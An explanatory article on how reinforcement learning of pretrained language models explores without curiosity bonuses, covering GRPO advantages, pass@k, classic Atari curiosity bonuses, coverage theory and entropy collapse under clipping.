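# Exploration in reinforcement learning of pretrained language models without curiosity bonuses

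## How language models learn by trial and error, and what a curiosity bonus adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, gets better at a task by acting and receiving a numerical score, the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) describes the basic method as trial and error: the agent acts at random, and if it succeeds, training makes it more likely to act that way again. The agent can't learn this way if its random actions never earn a reward, because training has no success to reinforce.

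Researchers who trained agents to play video games often ran into this problem, and many of them added a curiosity bonus, which is an extra reward during training for novel, surprising or rarely tried behaviour, regardless of the task reward. Large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots, have since learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems by reinforcement learning without such a bonus.

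### The language model as an agent

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, it learns these probabilities by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in the terms of reinforcement learning. The model is the policy. Its situation is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, and its action is the next token. A complete answer sampled during training is a rollout. The reward normally comes once, after the last token, so a bad step in the middle of a calculation receives no separate penalty.

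The base model is the language model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, and the pretrained prior is the set of probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to possible answers before it has received any reward. This prior is the biggest difference between language models and game-playing agents. An agent with newly initialised weights presses buttons more or less at random, whereas a pretrained model's first attempt at an algebra problem already uses algebra, though it may be wrong.

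In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Earlier methods scored answers with a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements, which RLVR replaces with a checking function. For a mathematics problem, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. *Tulu 3* used a reward of 10 for a correct answer, which changes only the scale, and trained on roughly 30,000 prompts. The gains were modest. Its smaller model, which had already gone through other fine-tuning, rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

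### One training step

Two algorithms dominate this kind of training, according to Yang and colleagues: PPO and GRPO. PPO trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, and judges each answer against that estimate. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the additional network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and judges each one against the others. DeepSeek at first scored them with a learned reward model, but the method works the same way with a checker. Each rollout receives an advantage:

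advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 8 rollouts for one problem and 1 of them is correct. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The correct rollout's advantage is 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65. Each wrong rollout gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38.

GRPO then assigns that number to every token in the rollout. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* simplifies the resulting update to a number for how good the outcome was, multiplied by the direction in which to change the model's weights to make a token more likely. Training therefore raises the probability of every token in the correct answer (+2.65), including those in any clumsy steps, and lowers the probability of tokens in the seven wrong answers (−0.38 each) by a smaller amount. To keep the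 change small, the algorithm limits how much credit it gives for a large shift in any one token's probability, and the standard version also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
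| 8 | 1 | 0 | none wrong |

The rarer a correct rollout is, the larger its advantage. If p is the fraction of rollouts that are correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is about 7.9 for a single success among 64. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) treats this growth as a source of instability and instead defines the advantage as the reward minus the mean. Neither version rewards novelty, since the advantage depends only on which answers are correct. Under the formula above, if one in eight rollouts is correct, every wrong answer gets −0.38, whether it tries a new method or repeats a familiar mistake.

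When none of the 8 attempts at a problem is correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls the problems where this keeps happening the "dead zone". It can be large. On that paper's hard problem set, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of problems even with 16 attempts at each. The model also learns nothing when all 8 attempts are correct, because the rewards are again equal. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards both kinds of group and samples more prompts until every group in the batch contains both correct and incorrect answers. Adding this filter, the last of several changes to the training recipe, raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. However, the filter does not help the model find a first correct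 answer to a problem it always fails.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance, across training checkpoints from two versions of GRPO. A weaker model will fail more problems outright whatever the cause of its weakness, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the lower performance comes from the missing signal.

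### Exploration by random sampling

Exploration means trying actions of unknown value to find better ones than the agent already takes. It is passive when the agent relies on random sampling from its current policy, and active when the agent or its training favours novel answers.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clear example of passive exploration. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company's engineers started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written solutions because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration. At each step they sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. Neither part rewarded novelty. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, with one attempt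 per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The 16 rollouts differed only because of chance in the choice of tokens. A setting called temperature controls how much chance there is. Close to 0, the model almost always picks its most probable token, and at higher values it picks improbable ones more often. DeepSeek used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Some other recipes add an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out, whether or not its answers are new. R1-Zero's published objective does not contain one. So if the model gave a line of reasoning a probability of one in a billion, nothing in the recipe would have pushed the model to try it.

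Whether sampling suffices therefore depends on how often the model succeeds by chance. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, its pass@16 is about 15% and its pass@64 is about 47%. These are also the chances that a GRPO group of 1, 16 or 64 rollouts contains a success, though a group of 1 would teach the model nothing because it has no other rollout for comparison. With 16 rollouts, the model would get a success to reinforce on roughly one visit to the problem in seven, which is slow but workable. If the model solves the problem only once in a million attempts, the chance with 16 rollouts falls to about 0.0016%, and making up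 for that with more sampling would take a great deal of compute.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Agents that start from nothing are usually in that last position, and the 1980s Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard demonstration. The player moves through rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. To reach the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of doing all of this by accident is the product of the chances of each part. Salimans and Chen estimate that random play earns about one reward every half a million steps.

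They also give a simplified version of the difficulty. An agent walks along a cliff and has two actions at each point. One moves it forward, and the other drops it off the edge and sends it back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. An agent that acts at random needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the end of a cliff N points long. That is about a million steps for 20 points, and each further point doubles the number.

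In 2016 most published agents still scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents without a bonus could find the first few rewards, but they needed help to get much further. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that even a random agent finds the first key every few hundred thousand steps, and that by 2018 several methods with no special exploration reliably reached about 2,500 points. An average human player scores 4,753.

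### Three classic bonuses

A curiosity bonus changes what the agent is paid for:

total reward = task reward + weight × novelty

The weight sets how much novelty counts against the task. Designers have mostly differed over how to measure novelty.

The oldest idea is to count visits and give the agent a large bonus for a new situation and a small one for a situation it has seen often. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) used a bonus of 0.05 / √(N + 0.01), where N is the number of visits. The bonus is 0.5 for a screen the agent has never seen, about 0.05 after one visit, and about 0.005 after a hundred. Exact counts are useless in a video game because almost no screen recurs pixel for pixel, so the paper estimated N from a statistical model of the screens. If seeing a screen once more sharply raises the probability the model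 assigns to it, the screen must have been unfamiliar. With this bonus, the agent consistently made its way through 15 of the 24 rooms on the game's first level.

A second measure is prediction error. The agent trains a network to predict what will happen next and collects a bonus when the prediction is wrong. In its simplest form, this rewards the agent for watching anything random. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves in a breeze, whose movements remain unpredictable but don't affect the agent. They had the network predict only the features of the scene that help identify the agent's last action, which leaves out most of what the agent cannot influence. They found the bonus crucial for reaching the only reward in a three-dimensional maze, which was up to 350 well-chosen steps away. An agent with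 no reward except curiosity also got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

In random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, a network with fixed random weights turns each screen of the game into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. Its error is the bonus, which is low for familiar screens and high for new ones. The second network does not have to predict what happens next, and the first always gives the same output for the same screen, so chance events in the game do not by themselves keep the error high.

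Burda and colleagues compared their bonus with PPO alone and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, on six games that are notoriously hard to explore:

| Game | No bonus | Next-screen prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
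| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

Random network distillation made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. A badly chosen bonus could do harm. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the next-screen bonus kept moving between two rooms, because random noise in the controls made each crossing unpredictable and so earned it a bonus. Random network distillation had side effects too. Once the agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. It also seldom learned to save its keys for the two doors at the end of the level, which requires giving up immediate rewards.

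Salimans and Chen reached 74,500 points with no curiosity bonus. They recorded one successful game, started the agent just before the end of the recording, and moved the starting point back as the agent improved, so the agent could always reach a reward with a little random play. The recording gave their agent information that the others lacked about where to find rewards.

A pretrained language model also starts with information, its pretrained prior, which may explain why R1-Zero could manage with random sampling. Researchers have nonetheless begun to adapt all three classic bonuses to language models. Does a capable pretrained model make curiosity bonuses unnecessary, or is sampling enough only where the base model already succeeds sometimes? A more philosophical question concerns instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the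 same intermediate goals. Does the success of models trained without a curiosity bonus count against the claim that such agents converge on curiosity?

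## Coverage, or how often the base model already produces a good answer

A program that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a 1 in 50,000^50 chance, or about 10^-235, of producing one particular 50-token answer. Now suppose a base model solves the same problem once in 1,000 attempts. If GRPO samples 8 rollouts per group, about one group in 125 will contain a correct answer to reinforce (1 − 0.999^8 ≈ 0.8%). The model learns nothing from the other groups, because all their answers are wrong.

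Coverage is how much probability the base model already gives to good answers. To write a particular 50-token answer once in 1,000 attempts, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average. A pretrained model and an untrained one both sample at random, and pretraining accounts for the whole difference in how often they produce a good answer.

### The coverage coefficient

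Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, expressed coverage as a number and proved how the cost of exploration depends on it. They start from a common training goal, which combines the reward with a penalty for drifting away from the base model:

average reward − β × distance from the base model

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy is the one that scores highest on this goal. The coverage coefficient, C, compares it with the base model:

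C = the largest value, over all prompts and answers, of (optimal policy's probability of the answer / base model's probability of the answer)

A low coefficient means good coverage. If C is 1, the base model is already optimal.

The coefficient is easy to calculate for a single problem with the usual RLVR reward of 1 or 0. If the base model is right with probability p, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and that factor is the coefficient:

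C = e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p × e^(1/β))

With p = 1/1,000 and a weak penalty of β = 0.05, C is almost exactly 1,000, the average number of samples needed to get the first success. With a stronger penalty of β = 0.2, C is only about 129, because the penalty keeps even the optimal policy so close to the base model that the optimal policy answers correctly only about 13% of the time. C is close to 1/p when the penalty is weak, and it never exceeds e^(1/β).

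p is the total probability of all correct answers, so a solution that the model could word in many ways may have good coverage even if each wording is very improbable. But a single hard problem can determine the coefficient C for a whole training set. If a model solves 999 problems half the time and the last one once in a million attempts, C is about a million when the penalty is weak enough.

### Checking answers and sampling them

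Foster and colleagues count the number of answers an algorithm samples from the model separately from the number it gets checked. In GRPO the two numbers are the same, since every rollout gets a reward. But an algorithm could sample many answers and get only a few checked.

Their example of passive exploration is an algorithm called OnlineDPO. At each step it samples two answers from the current policy, gets a reward for both, and refits the policy so that its preference between answers matches the difference in reward. In the worst case, this algorithm must have on the order of C answers checked before it learns a good policy (or e^(1/β), if that is smaller). Xie and colleagues proved this in 2024, and they also proposed a remedy, XPO, which adds a bonus to OnlineDPO's training objective to encourage active exploration. The number of answers that XPO needs to have checked does not depend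 on coverage at all. It grows at most in proportion to

d² × log(1/δ) / ε²

where d is the number of features that describe an answer, ε is how far the result may fall short of the optimum, and δ is the chance of failure that the user will accept.

XPO's bonus turns a well-behaved optimisation problem into one that may have many false optima, and Foster and colleagues knew of no method guaranteed to solve it in a reasonable time, even for very simple models.

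They then proved that no algorithm in their framework can completely avoid depending on coverage. Unless it has at least an eighth of all possible answers checked, the number of answers it must sample grows with C in the worst case, up to a ceiling that depends on β and the number of features. The proof uses a single prompt with one good answer, to which the base model gives very little probability. An algorithm can sample from the base model until that answer turns up, which takes about C attempts, or it can change the model's parameters and sample from the altered versions. But an altered model is likely to produce the answer only if its parameters are close to the right ones, and the time needed to find those grows exponentially with the number of features.

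SpannerSampling, an algorithm that Foster and colleagues designed, comes as close to this limit as the theory allows in its dependence on coverage, and it needs few answers checked. It has two phases:

1. It samples a large number of answer pairs from the base model, but asks for rewards only when the difference between the two answers is unlike the differences it has already recorded. This collection stays small no matter how many pairs the algorithm samples.
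2. It uses the collected rewards to estimate the reward of any answer. It then samples more answers from the base model and keeps those with high estimated rewards more often, ignoring the estimate where the collection offers too little evidence for it. It has the answers it keeps checked, improves the estimate and repeats.

C affects how many answers are sampled but not how many are checked. SpannerSampling therefore uses novelty to choose which answers to check, an idea that has since inspired a novelty bonus for language models. But it samples every answer from the base model, so it can't find anything that the base model never writes. Even after training, the final policy may need about C samples from the base model to produce each answer, whereas a model trained with GRPO needs one.

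Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a better training objective cannot achieve the same result without the additional sampling. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Any algorithm that changes only the training objective, and samples its answers from the policies it trains, must either run slowly or use more checked answers than necessary. The proof builds a hard logic problem into the features, so that a policy rarely produces an informative answer unless its parameters nearly solve it. This rules out a general guarantee of efficiency for bonuses such as XPO's, but they could still help on the problems language models are given in practice.

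### A coefficient of one million

If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and β = 0.05, C is about a million. A million random samples have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer, and three million have a 95% chance. Finding the first correct answer to this one problem would take, on average, almost a fifth as many rollouts as all of R1-Zero's training.

The table compares the three algorithms on this problem, with 10 features and an allowed shortfall of ε = 0.05. The numbers are only rough orders of magnitude because they leave out constants and logarithms.

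| Algorithm | Answers checked | Answers sampled |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineDPO (passive) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| XPO | 40,000 | no practical guarantee |
| SpannerSampling | 40,000 | at least 1,000,000 |

SpannerSampling, like OnlineDPO, must keep sampling until a correct answer appears. The proven upper bound on the number of answers it samples is about 6 × 10^17 in this example, much higher than a million.

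Checking fewer answers is valuable when each check needs an expert's time or a laboratory experiment. In RLVR on mathematics problems, however, most of the compute goes to generating the answers, and SpannerSampling would mostly save on checking them, which takes almost no compute.

The saving also depends on having few features. In some language models with 4 billion parameters, the last layer describes each token with 2,560 features. With that many features, the same formula gives an upper limit of 2.6 billion checked answers, so it no longer guarantees any advantage over passive sampling when the coefficient is one million. The theorem on sampling is weak when there are few features, because an algorithm could search through the possible parameters.

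All of these results concern linear softmax policies, which adjust the base model's probabilities using a weighted sum of fixed features. This is roughly like training only the last layer of a language model, whereas reinforcement learning usually changes the other layers too, which changes the features. The lower bounds are also for worst cases built around a single prompt, where the algorithm can't learn anything useful from other problems. A real model trains on thousands of problems, and what it learns from the easier ones may make it much more likely to solve a problem that it initially solves once in a million attempts.

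A high coefficient can also come from many small improvements. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of the right token at each of 20 steps, the ratio for the whole answer is 2^20, or just over a million, even though the base model is never far off at any one step. Foster and colleagues describe a version of SpannerSampling that explores step by step, so the number of samples it needs depends on the ratio for a single step, which is 2 in this example. It works backwards from the last token, much as Salimans and Chen moved their agent's starting point back from the end of a recorded game. The result holds only if the optimal policy can be written in the same token-by-token form. Foster and colleagues consider the algorithm a proof of concept because its other requirements are much higher.

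### How much pretraining is enough

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining reinforcement learning starts to work. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of which came from high-quality mathematics. They then applied GRPO directly to copies of the model saved during pretraining, with 32 rollouts per problem and a small additional reward for the right format. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of the school-level problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%.

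A 2% success rate is high enough for random sampling to find correct answers often. If the model had a 2% chance of solving each problem, almost half of its groups of 32 rollouts would contain at least one correct answer.

Training was unreliable this early, though. For copies that had seen between 4 and 10 billion tokens, whether a run succeeded depended on the random seed, the number that determines its chance events. In one failed run, the average reward on held-out problems reached only 0.1, which the model could earn from the format alone. The 18% comes from a successful run. By 10 billion tokens the problem had disappeared, and reinforcement learning alone did about as well on GSM8K as the usual two-stage procedure, in which the model first learns from written solutions.

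Results were weaker on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. When Bansal and colleagues tried a 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same text, it scored higher before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more than the 1-billion-parameter model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain substantially larger. This also made pretraining a fifth longer, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that relevant knowledge mattered more than size for the gain from reinforcement learning.

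Sampling more answers per problem did not have the same effect. The team counted how many of 64 attempts at each problem a model got right, and built an easy training set (at least 16 correct) and a hard one (at most 8). Training with 5 rollouts per problem led to about the same final accuracy as training with 64, and used less computing. Simple probability helps explain this. If a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts, a group of 5 rollouts contains a success about 8% of the time and a group of 64 about 64% of the time. The larger group is about eight times as likely to contain a success, but it uses almost thirteen times as many rollouts.

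The saved copies with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the earlier score as a low-compute test of whether training is likely to work. Some of this relationship is unsurprising, since a model that starts out better would probably finish better even if every model gained the same amount.

Other research suggests that basic reasoning can appear much later. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that when training pipelines keep most explicit examples of reasoning for after pretraining, even the simplest two-hop reasoning, which combines two facts, begins to emerge only at 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The paper recommends including explicit examples of reasoning early in pretraining. This late emergence is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' result, because their pretraining text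 contained far more mathematics than ordinary web text does.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, examined the same question in chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

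The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained for longer also improved faster. The same pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

They also looked for the best split of a fixed computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When the budget was small, starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for having a weaker pretrained model. Once the model was pretrained well enough, further pretraining added less, so it was better to use more of the budget for reinforcement learning.

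One of their findings suggests that coverage may not be a fixed limit. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning could make the model choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, although it also reinforced some wrong ones. A very unlikely move can still be sampled, and practice on easier puzzles may make it more likely. Foster and colleagues' proof doesn't account for practice on easier puzzles because its worst case has only one prompt.

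Chess also shows that an agent can sometimes learn without a pretrained prior. Shen and colleagues point to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned entirely by playing against itself. A beginner playing an equally weak opponent still wins some games, so AlphaZero had successes to learn from at the start. A model solving mathematics problems has no such opponent, and if it answers at random, it will almost never be right. Shen and colleagues consider it impractical, for now, to train language models to reason from experience alone.

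### Variety without coverage

A base model can produce very varied answers and still have poor coverage. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is zero if the model always chooses the same token and high if it spreads its probability over many. A model with higher entropy is not necessarily a better starting point for reinforcement learning, even though it tries more things.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, tested this by changing the pretraining objective. One variant strengthened the usual push towards the token that comes next in the text, which concentrated the model's probabilities on fewer tokens. Another weakened that push, which spread the probabilities out. A further variant penalised the model for giving probability to tokens outside its 100 most likely. They trained each model on 600 billion tokens in total, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with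 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives each model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after GRPO.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard | Concentrated | Spread out | Unlikely tokens penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 20.5% | 21.3% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| 10 billion | 14.4% | 16.2% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| 20 billion | 34.8% | 36.1% | 32.4% | 36.0% |

The two larger models use only about 0.5 billion and 1 billion of their parameters per token, which may be why the 10-billion-parameter model scores lower than the smallest model.

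Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works better from a precise prior than from a diverse one. The final scores support this for the two larger models, where the concentrated version beat the spread-out one by 1.7 and 3.7 percentage points. At 4 billion parameters, the two versions scored practically the same. The spread-out version of the largest model also had a slightly higher pass@64 than the concentrated one (68.0% against 67.5%). Higher entropy did not reliably help or hurt, but it clearly wasn't a substitute for coverage. The entropy of the spread-out models also fell rapidly early in reinforcement learning.

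Precision may help partly because answers can be long. Suppose a model has a 1% chance at every step of choosing a token that ruins the solution. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without choosing one is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. If the risk at each step falls to 0.1%, that chance rises to 37%. The effect is smaller in practice because real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes. Even so, removing a little probability from bad tokens can make good answers much more common.

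### Reinforcement learning with a trillion parameters

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the R1-Zero approach at a much larger scale, to base models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They sampled and rewarded answers much as DeepSeek had, again with no reward for novelty.

In the first stage of training, the larger model reached 89.06% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 71.72% after 5,200. R1-Zero reached 77.9%. The smaller model also needed an extra hand-designed reward to organise its reasoning clearly and check its own work, whereas the larger model began to do both without one. This is some evidence that a more capable base model needs less reward engineering, though the extra reward was for particular reasoning habits and not for exploration.

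Tang and colleagues did make one change to help the models explore. GRPO usually limits how far a token's probability can shift, which mostly holds back tokens that were rare to begin with. The researchers let the model keep learning from those tokens. On the smaller model, this reduced the share of problems with no correct rollout much faster than standard GRPO did, but made training less stable. The change can only strengthen rare choices the model has already sampled, so the exploration was still passive.

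They argue that the knowledge a model gains in pretraining is a "rigid upper bound" on what this kind of training can achieve, and that reinforcement learning cannot invent a mathematical concept or proof technique that was missing from the pretraining text. Their measurements partly support this view. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving.

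However, none of their experiments tested the claim directly, for instance by leaving a technique out of the pretraining text and checking whether the model could rediscover it. The gap between the two models is not conclusive either, because a larger model may start with better coverage, learn more from each success, or both. Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 104-billion-parameter base model on solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and it reached 86.2% on AIME 2024. This smaller model could therefore score much higher than the 71.72% it had achieved through its own sampling.

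## Entropy collapse and what it says about exploration

Reinforcement learning changes how much a model explores, because each update changes the probabilities used to sample the next rollouts. In many runs, the model's choices become far less random early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. *DAPO* describes this in plain GRPO training, where the rollouts in some groups were almost identical. The rollouts in such a group are usually all correct or all wrong, in which case the model learns nothing from them.

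### Tokens, answers and methods

For a single choice of token, entropy is

H = −Σ p × ln p

where the sum runs over all the tokens the model could choose and p is the probability of each. Raising e to the power H turns the entropy into an effective number of choices.

| Probabilities of two tokens | Entropy | Effective number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 1.65 |
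| 99% and 1% | 0.06 | 1.06 |

Training software usually reports token entropy, the average of H over all the positions in the model's answers. If all answers have the same length, the entropy of whole answers is this average multiplied by the length. An average of 0.3 over 1,000 tokens gives 300, the same entropy as a uniform choice among e^300, or about 10^130, answers. If the average falls to 0.01, the total is 10, which corresponds to about 22,000 equally likely answers. So a model with almost no token entropy may still seldom write exactly the same long answer twice.

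A model with high entropy may still solve a problem the same way every time. It could solve a quadratic equation by factorising, completing the square or using the formula, and it could word each solution in many ways. Neither kind of entropy distinguishes a change of method from a change of wording.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of whole answers into exact parts. If p is the chance that an answer is correct, then

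entropy of answers = entropy of being right or wrong + p × entropy among correct answers + (1 − p) × entropy among wrong answers

For correct answers with sound reasoning, they split the entropy again into variety of method and variety of wording within each method. A fall in total entropy could therefore mean that the model makes fewer kinds of mistakes, uses fewer methods or uses fewer wordings for each method.

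### A formula linking entropy to accuracy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied entropy collapse in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families. They trained the models on mathematics and programming problems, using GRPO and several related algorithms, and did nothing to keep entropy up. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, both figures were above 93%.

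They found that one formula fitted all their runs:

R = −a × e^H + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1, so the formula implies a maximum accuracy of b − a. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is about 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 43% at 0.3, and 50% at zero.

Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The formula's constants changed smoothly with model size, and switching between three algorithms did not noticeably change them. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when it has no entropy left.

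However, a good fit does not establish this, because accuracy and entropy both move steadily in one direction during the same run. Accuracy may level off because the model has learned most of what it can from its training problems, and entropy may fall because the model has become confident in its answers. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula may not be universal, since other teams saw different entropy patterns with other models or when they trained on answers from outside the current policy.

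### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for how one update changes entropy:

change in entropy ≈ −step size × covariance of (log probability, advantage)

The covariance is positive when the tokens the model considers probable also tend to have high advantages. (This is the rule for an idealised method called natural policy gradient. For the ordinary method, the advantage in the formula is multiplied by the token's probability.)

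Suppose a model answers with a single token, either A with probability 80% or B with probability 20%, so its entropy is 0.50. If A is correct, GRPO gives A an advantage of +0.5 and B an advantage of −2, on average. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then 0.55, and an update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the entropy to about 0.44. If B is correct, A gets −0.5 and B gets +2, the covariance is −0.55, and the same size of update raises the entropy to about 0.55.

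A capable pretrained model is usually in the first case, since the answers to which it assigns high probability are often right. Training then makes those answers even more probable. In Cui and colleagues' test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones. Discovering a rare correct answer raises entropy at first, but further training on that answer eventually lowers it.

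Yu and colleagues tested the rule on 11 training runs of their own. It correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved copies of the model, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. These results are much stronger evidence for the explanation of why entropy falls than for the claim that accuracy depends on entropy.

A few tokens have a disproportionate effect on entropy. In the first training step of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average covariance was 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 for the top 0.02%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, those in correct answers. But lowering the probability of a token that is already unlikely also reduces entropy, as happens with B when A is correct.

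### How clipping affects rare tokens

Clipping contributes to the collapse along with the reward. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how far those updates can shift a token's probability. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token in a correct answer gets no further credit once its probability reaches 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the answer, and a token in a wrong answer gets no further penalty once its probability falls to 0.8 times the original.

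*DAPO* points out that the upper limit constrains rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so it is effectively unconstrained. The tokens that hit the upper limit in *DAPO*'s training had an average probability below 0.2.

The remedy in *DAPO*, called clip-higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28, so the rare token can rise to 0.0128. Even if the token appears in a correct answer every time, it needs at least 22 batches to get from 1% to 50% under the old limit, and 16 under the new one. *DAPO* kept the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push rare tokens towards zero. Clip-higher kept entropy up and raised the score on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%.

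Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the two clipping limits have opposite effects on entropy. They isolated these effects by using random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. In their theory, such rewards don't change entropy on average without clipping. But with both limits set at 0.2, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy further, and tightening the lower limit raised it.

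The pretrained prior explains this. Before reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters already gave one token a probability of at least 90% at 78% of the positions in its answers. A probability that high cannot rise by a fifth without exceeding 100%, and it would have to fall to about 72% before the lower limit applied. Both limits therefore mostly affect rare tokens. The upper limit restricts chance increases in their probability, which lowers entropy, while the lower limit restricts chance decreases, which preserves it. When both limits are set to 0.2, the upper one has the larger effect. Park and colleagues repeated the test on a model with newly initialised weights, which gives all tokens similar probabilities, and its entropy stayed roughly constant.

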